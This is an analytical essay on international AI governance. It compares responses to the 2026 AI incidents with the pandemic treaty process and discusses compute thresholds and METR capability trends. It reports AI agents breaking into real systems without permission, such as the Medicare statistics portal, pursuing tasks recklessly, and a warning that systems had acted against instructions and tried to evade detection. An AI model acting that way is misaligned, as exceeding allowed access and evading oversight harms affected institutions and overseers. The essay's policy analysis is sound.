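A conditional promise to pause AI development is easier to make than an immediate ban, since a government can sign it in the hope that the pause will never come. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI far beyond human ability until there are proper safeguards, potentially for decades. Governments that signed such an agreement would give up something valuable at once, so they would probably need a much greater shock to accept it.

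A conditional promise may be harder to keep, however, because a government's interests can change, as India's did over vaccine exports. A government whose companies were ahead in AI would be ordered to pause just when their newest model was most powerful, and perhaps most useful to its army. The proposal includes inspections and chip tracking, which would help others detect cheating, but each state would still have to enforce the pause on its own developers.

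The trigger would also depend on difficult judgements. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests can't yet certify that a model is safe. The institutes could disagree about the same results, as members of the WHO's emergency committee did in January 2020, and far more money would be at stake.

A prepared AI treaty would go out of date faster than a health treaty. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better methods also let developers achieve the same results with less computing. Suppose the amount they need falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations when governments drafted the treaty would take about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later, and a threshold still set at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

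Even the opt-out rule in the health regulations, with its twelve-month wait, would be a slow way to revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would instead let the safety institutes set and revise it. The pandemic record supports that choice, since the fastest decisions came from officials who already had the authority to make them. But governments may hesitate to give foreign experts such authority, because a small change in the threshold could bring their leading company under the treaty.

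Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm. They therefore want governments to require companies to report harmful incidents, and to let the public report them too. Any government can start this without waiting for a treaty. The reports would also record what went wrong while the evidence was fresh. Investigators of COVID-19's origin never fully obtained such records.

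## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into real computer systems without permission. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, so they fall well short of the emergency that many people expect to force an agreement. Still, within four months of the first disclosures, groups of governments had issued two joint declarations, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the UN Secretary-General had asked for a global framework. These responses are a small early test of whether AI incidents speed up agreement.

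### The incidents

On 19 June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct how slowly word of the breach spread. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

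Other models broke into outside systems while companies were testing the models' cybersecurity skills. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed intrusions by their models.

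In the last disclosure, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. All the international responses described below came before the announcement, so none was a public reaction to it. But the companies had told the US government first, and American officials may have known about the weaknesses during some of the November talks.

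### What governments agreed

No official can declare an AI emergency the way the WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency, so there is no obvious day to start counting from. The count in the table starts on 30 July, when Anthropic began its disclosures.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Days after 30 July | Parties | Binding? | Deadline | Are the incidents given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
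| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 53 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | No | None | Yes, in general terms |
| Dialogue and incident channel | 26 September | 58 | United States and China | A political commitment | Next meeting by November | No particular incident |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 102 | Nine states and nine companies | No | None | Only indirectly |
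| Shenzhen talks | 19 November | 112 | United States and China | No | None | No particular incident |
| Guterres's call for a framework | 23 November | 116 | The UN Secretary-General | No | Within a year | In general terms |

Finland's president published the September statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), where "frontier" means the most capable models. The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Chatham House and others have proposed similar triggers, but the signatories committed only to asking others to look into the idea. According to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia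 push for tougher AI* (2026), the number of countries had risen to 21 by 22 September. The United States and China were not among them.

On 23 September, experts and executives briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of systems that had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for rapid reporting. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Australia about a breach it had recorded a month before that.

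Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The pandemic record suggests that this would be among the easier agreements to reach. A convention already bans biological weapons, so governments that comply with it would give up very little.

#### The United States and China

Three days later the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, announced their own agreement. They would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz adds that it was unclear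 which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

Both governments confirmed the arrangement on 26 September, at the end of a summit in Washington. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. They could still agree on a channel because it limits neither country's companies and lets each government decide what to disclose.

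The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how it would work. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China shortly before the meeting, so the two governments were evidently willing to talk about restraint while continuing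 to compete.

#### The Paris Call

The French presidency published the Paris Call on 9 November (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, though press counts differ slightly. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

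In the most concrete promise, developers commit to having mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Most of the other promises are softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a qualification much like those that critics of the pandemic treaty complained about. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

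The Paris Call also mentions the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but contains no dates. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. CeSIA is right about enforcement, since the Call provides no way to check whether signatories have kept their word and no consequence if they haven't.

#### A deadline from the Secretary-General

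António Guterres made his appeal on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, and said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

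A Secretary-General can't impose a deadline on governments. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to pursue this one. His earlier deadline for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons is not encouraging. In 2023 he called for a binding treaty by 2026, but on 24 November 2026 he was still asking the Security Council for negotiations to begin, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

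The summit also produced an early version of the dispute that held up the pandemic treaty. Its final statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI processors. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Nobody has opened treaty negotiations, but some governments already link safety to access.

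#### Measures at home

The firmest dates are in a national measure, the White House accord, which President Trump and a group of AI companies signed on 29 September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes this set of voluntary commitments as focused mainly on self-regulation. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord is no more binding than the Paris Call, but setting a date required the consent of only one government and six companies.

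Australia may go further. After the Medicare breach, its government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age reports that the breach also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

### Whether the incidents were the cause

The September Call has the clearest link to the incidents. It cites AI systems' recent "unauthorized access to real-world systems" as a reason for acting, and Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese signed it. He described the Medicare breach in a UN speech that week (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The Paris Call names no incident but cites the September Call as part of the groundwork for its own commitments. Accounts of the US-Chinese agreements do not link them to any particular incident, although the channel is obviously meant for future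 ones.

A declaration that mentions an incident may still have had other causes, because drafters cite whatever supports their text. The September signatories also cited warnings from scientists and executives about the pace of development. Governments had made similar statements without any such incident. At the British summit of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The United States and China both signed the 2023 declaration, but neither signed the September Call or the Paris Call. The promise Bessent described also has a precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

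The incidents probably affected what governments discussed more than whether they met. Reporting serious incidents is a theme of the September Call, the US-Chinese channel, the Paris Call and Guterres's speech. The Medicare breach made the reason easy to see, because a company had decided when to tell the government concerned, whom to tell and how much to say. Unlike with dangerous outbreaks, states have no duty to report AI incidents to one another, and they have no common definition of what they would have to report.

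So far, governments have responded much as they did to the pandemic. Leaders made statements quickly, a few governments reached arrangements that required little of them, and nobody accepted a new binding duty. The first proposals came sooner than in the pandemic. A group of leaders suggested a new international institution for AI after 53 days, whereas Charles Michel proposed a pandemic treaty about ten months after the WHO raised the alarm. This comparison makes the AI response look better than it was, because people had been proposing such institutions for years and the September signatories asked only for someone to explore the idea. No organization has yet given negotiators a mandate, a step that took 22 months after the COVID-19 alarm.

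### Why the test is weak

The incidents were mild. Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. Even the far more damaging WannaCry attack hardly changed international rules, so nobody should have expected a treaty from these incidents. The Medicare breach also doesn't fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event very well. It revealed possible harm, but the company knew weeks before the government, and officials knew before the public. It directly affected only one country, whereas people who have studied what makes crises productive usually look for harm to the major powers at the same time.

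Someone who believes that crises speed up international agreement can fairly say that 2026 didn't include a real crisis, but only if they wouldn't have counted a quick treaty after that year's incidents as evidence for their view.

Governments have also had very little time. By 5 December, 128 days had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure. After Chernobyl, the most favourable case, governments took 153 days to adopt their two conventions. Michel's proposal came about five months after early June 2020, when 128 days had passed since the COVID-19 alarm. People who expect a crisis to produce a treaty within two years and people who expect no treaty would both have predicted none by now, so the absence of a treaty is only weak evidence for either view.

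The weaknesses in cryptography could become a better test because systems in many countries rely on the same methods. But fixing them may not require much agreement. The companies said that newer American standards are unaffected, and any government can move its own networks to those standards without waiting for others. Knowledge of how to exploit the weaknesses would be harder to share, because a government that had it might be able to read other countries' secrets and would have a reason to keep the method to itself.

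### Treaty talks at the pace of AI

The technology may also change greatly while negotiators talk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

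The talks on the Pandemic Agreement took 42 months. If time horizons kept METR's pace of doubling every 3.6 months for that long, they would double about 11.7 times and grow roughly 3,300-fold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so they would reach almost 90,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

This illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another year, let alone three and a half, and a "40-year task" may not mean much when no one could give a person such a task for comparison. The doubling time seems fairly reliable for the period METR has measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons of individual models were much less certain.

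A more serious objection is that test results may exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so performance on real work is improving more slowly than the extrapolations suggest. A constant gap would matter less, since a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace.

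Even if the true doubling time is twice as long, at 7.2 months, time horizons would double almost six times in 42 months, making them 57 times as long. Guterres's one-year deadline would be extremely fast for a global framework, but if governments met it, time horizons growing at that rate would still have more than tripled by then.
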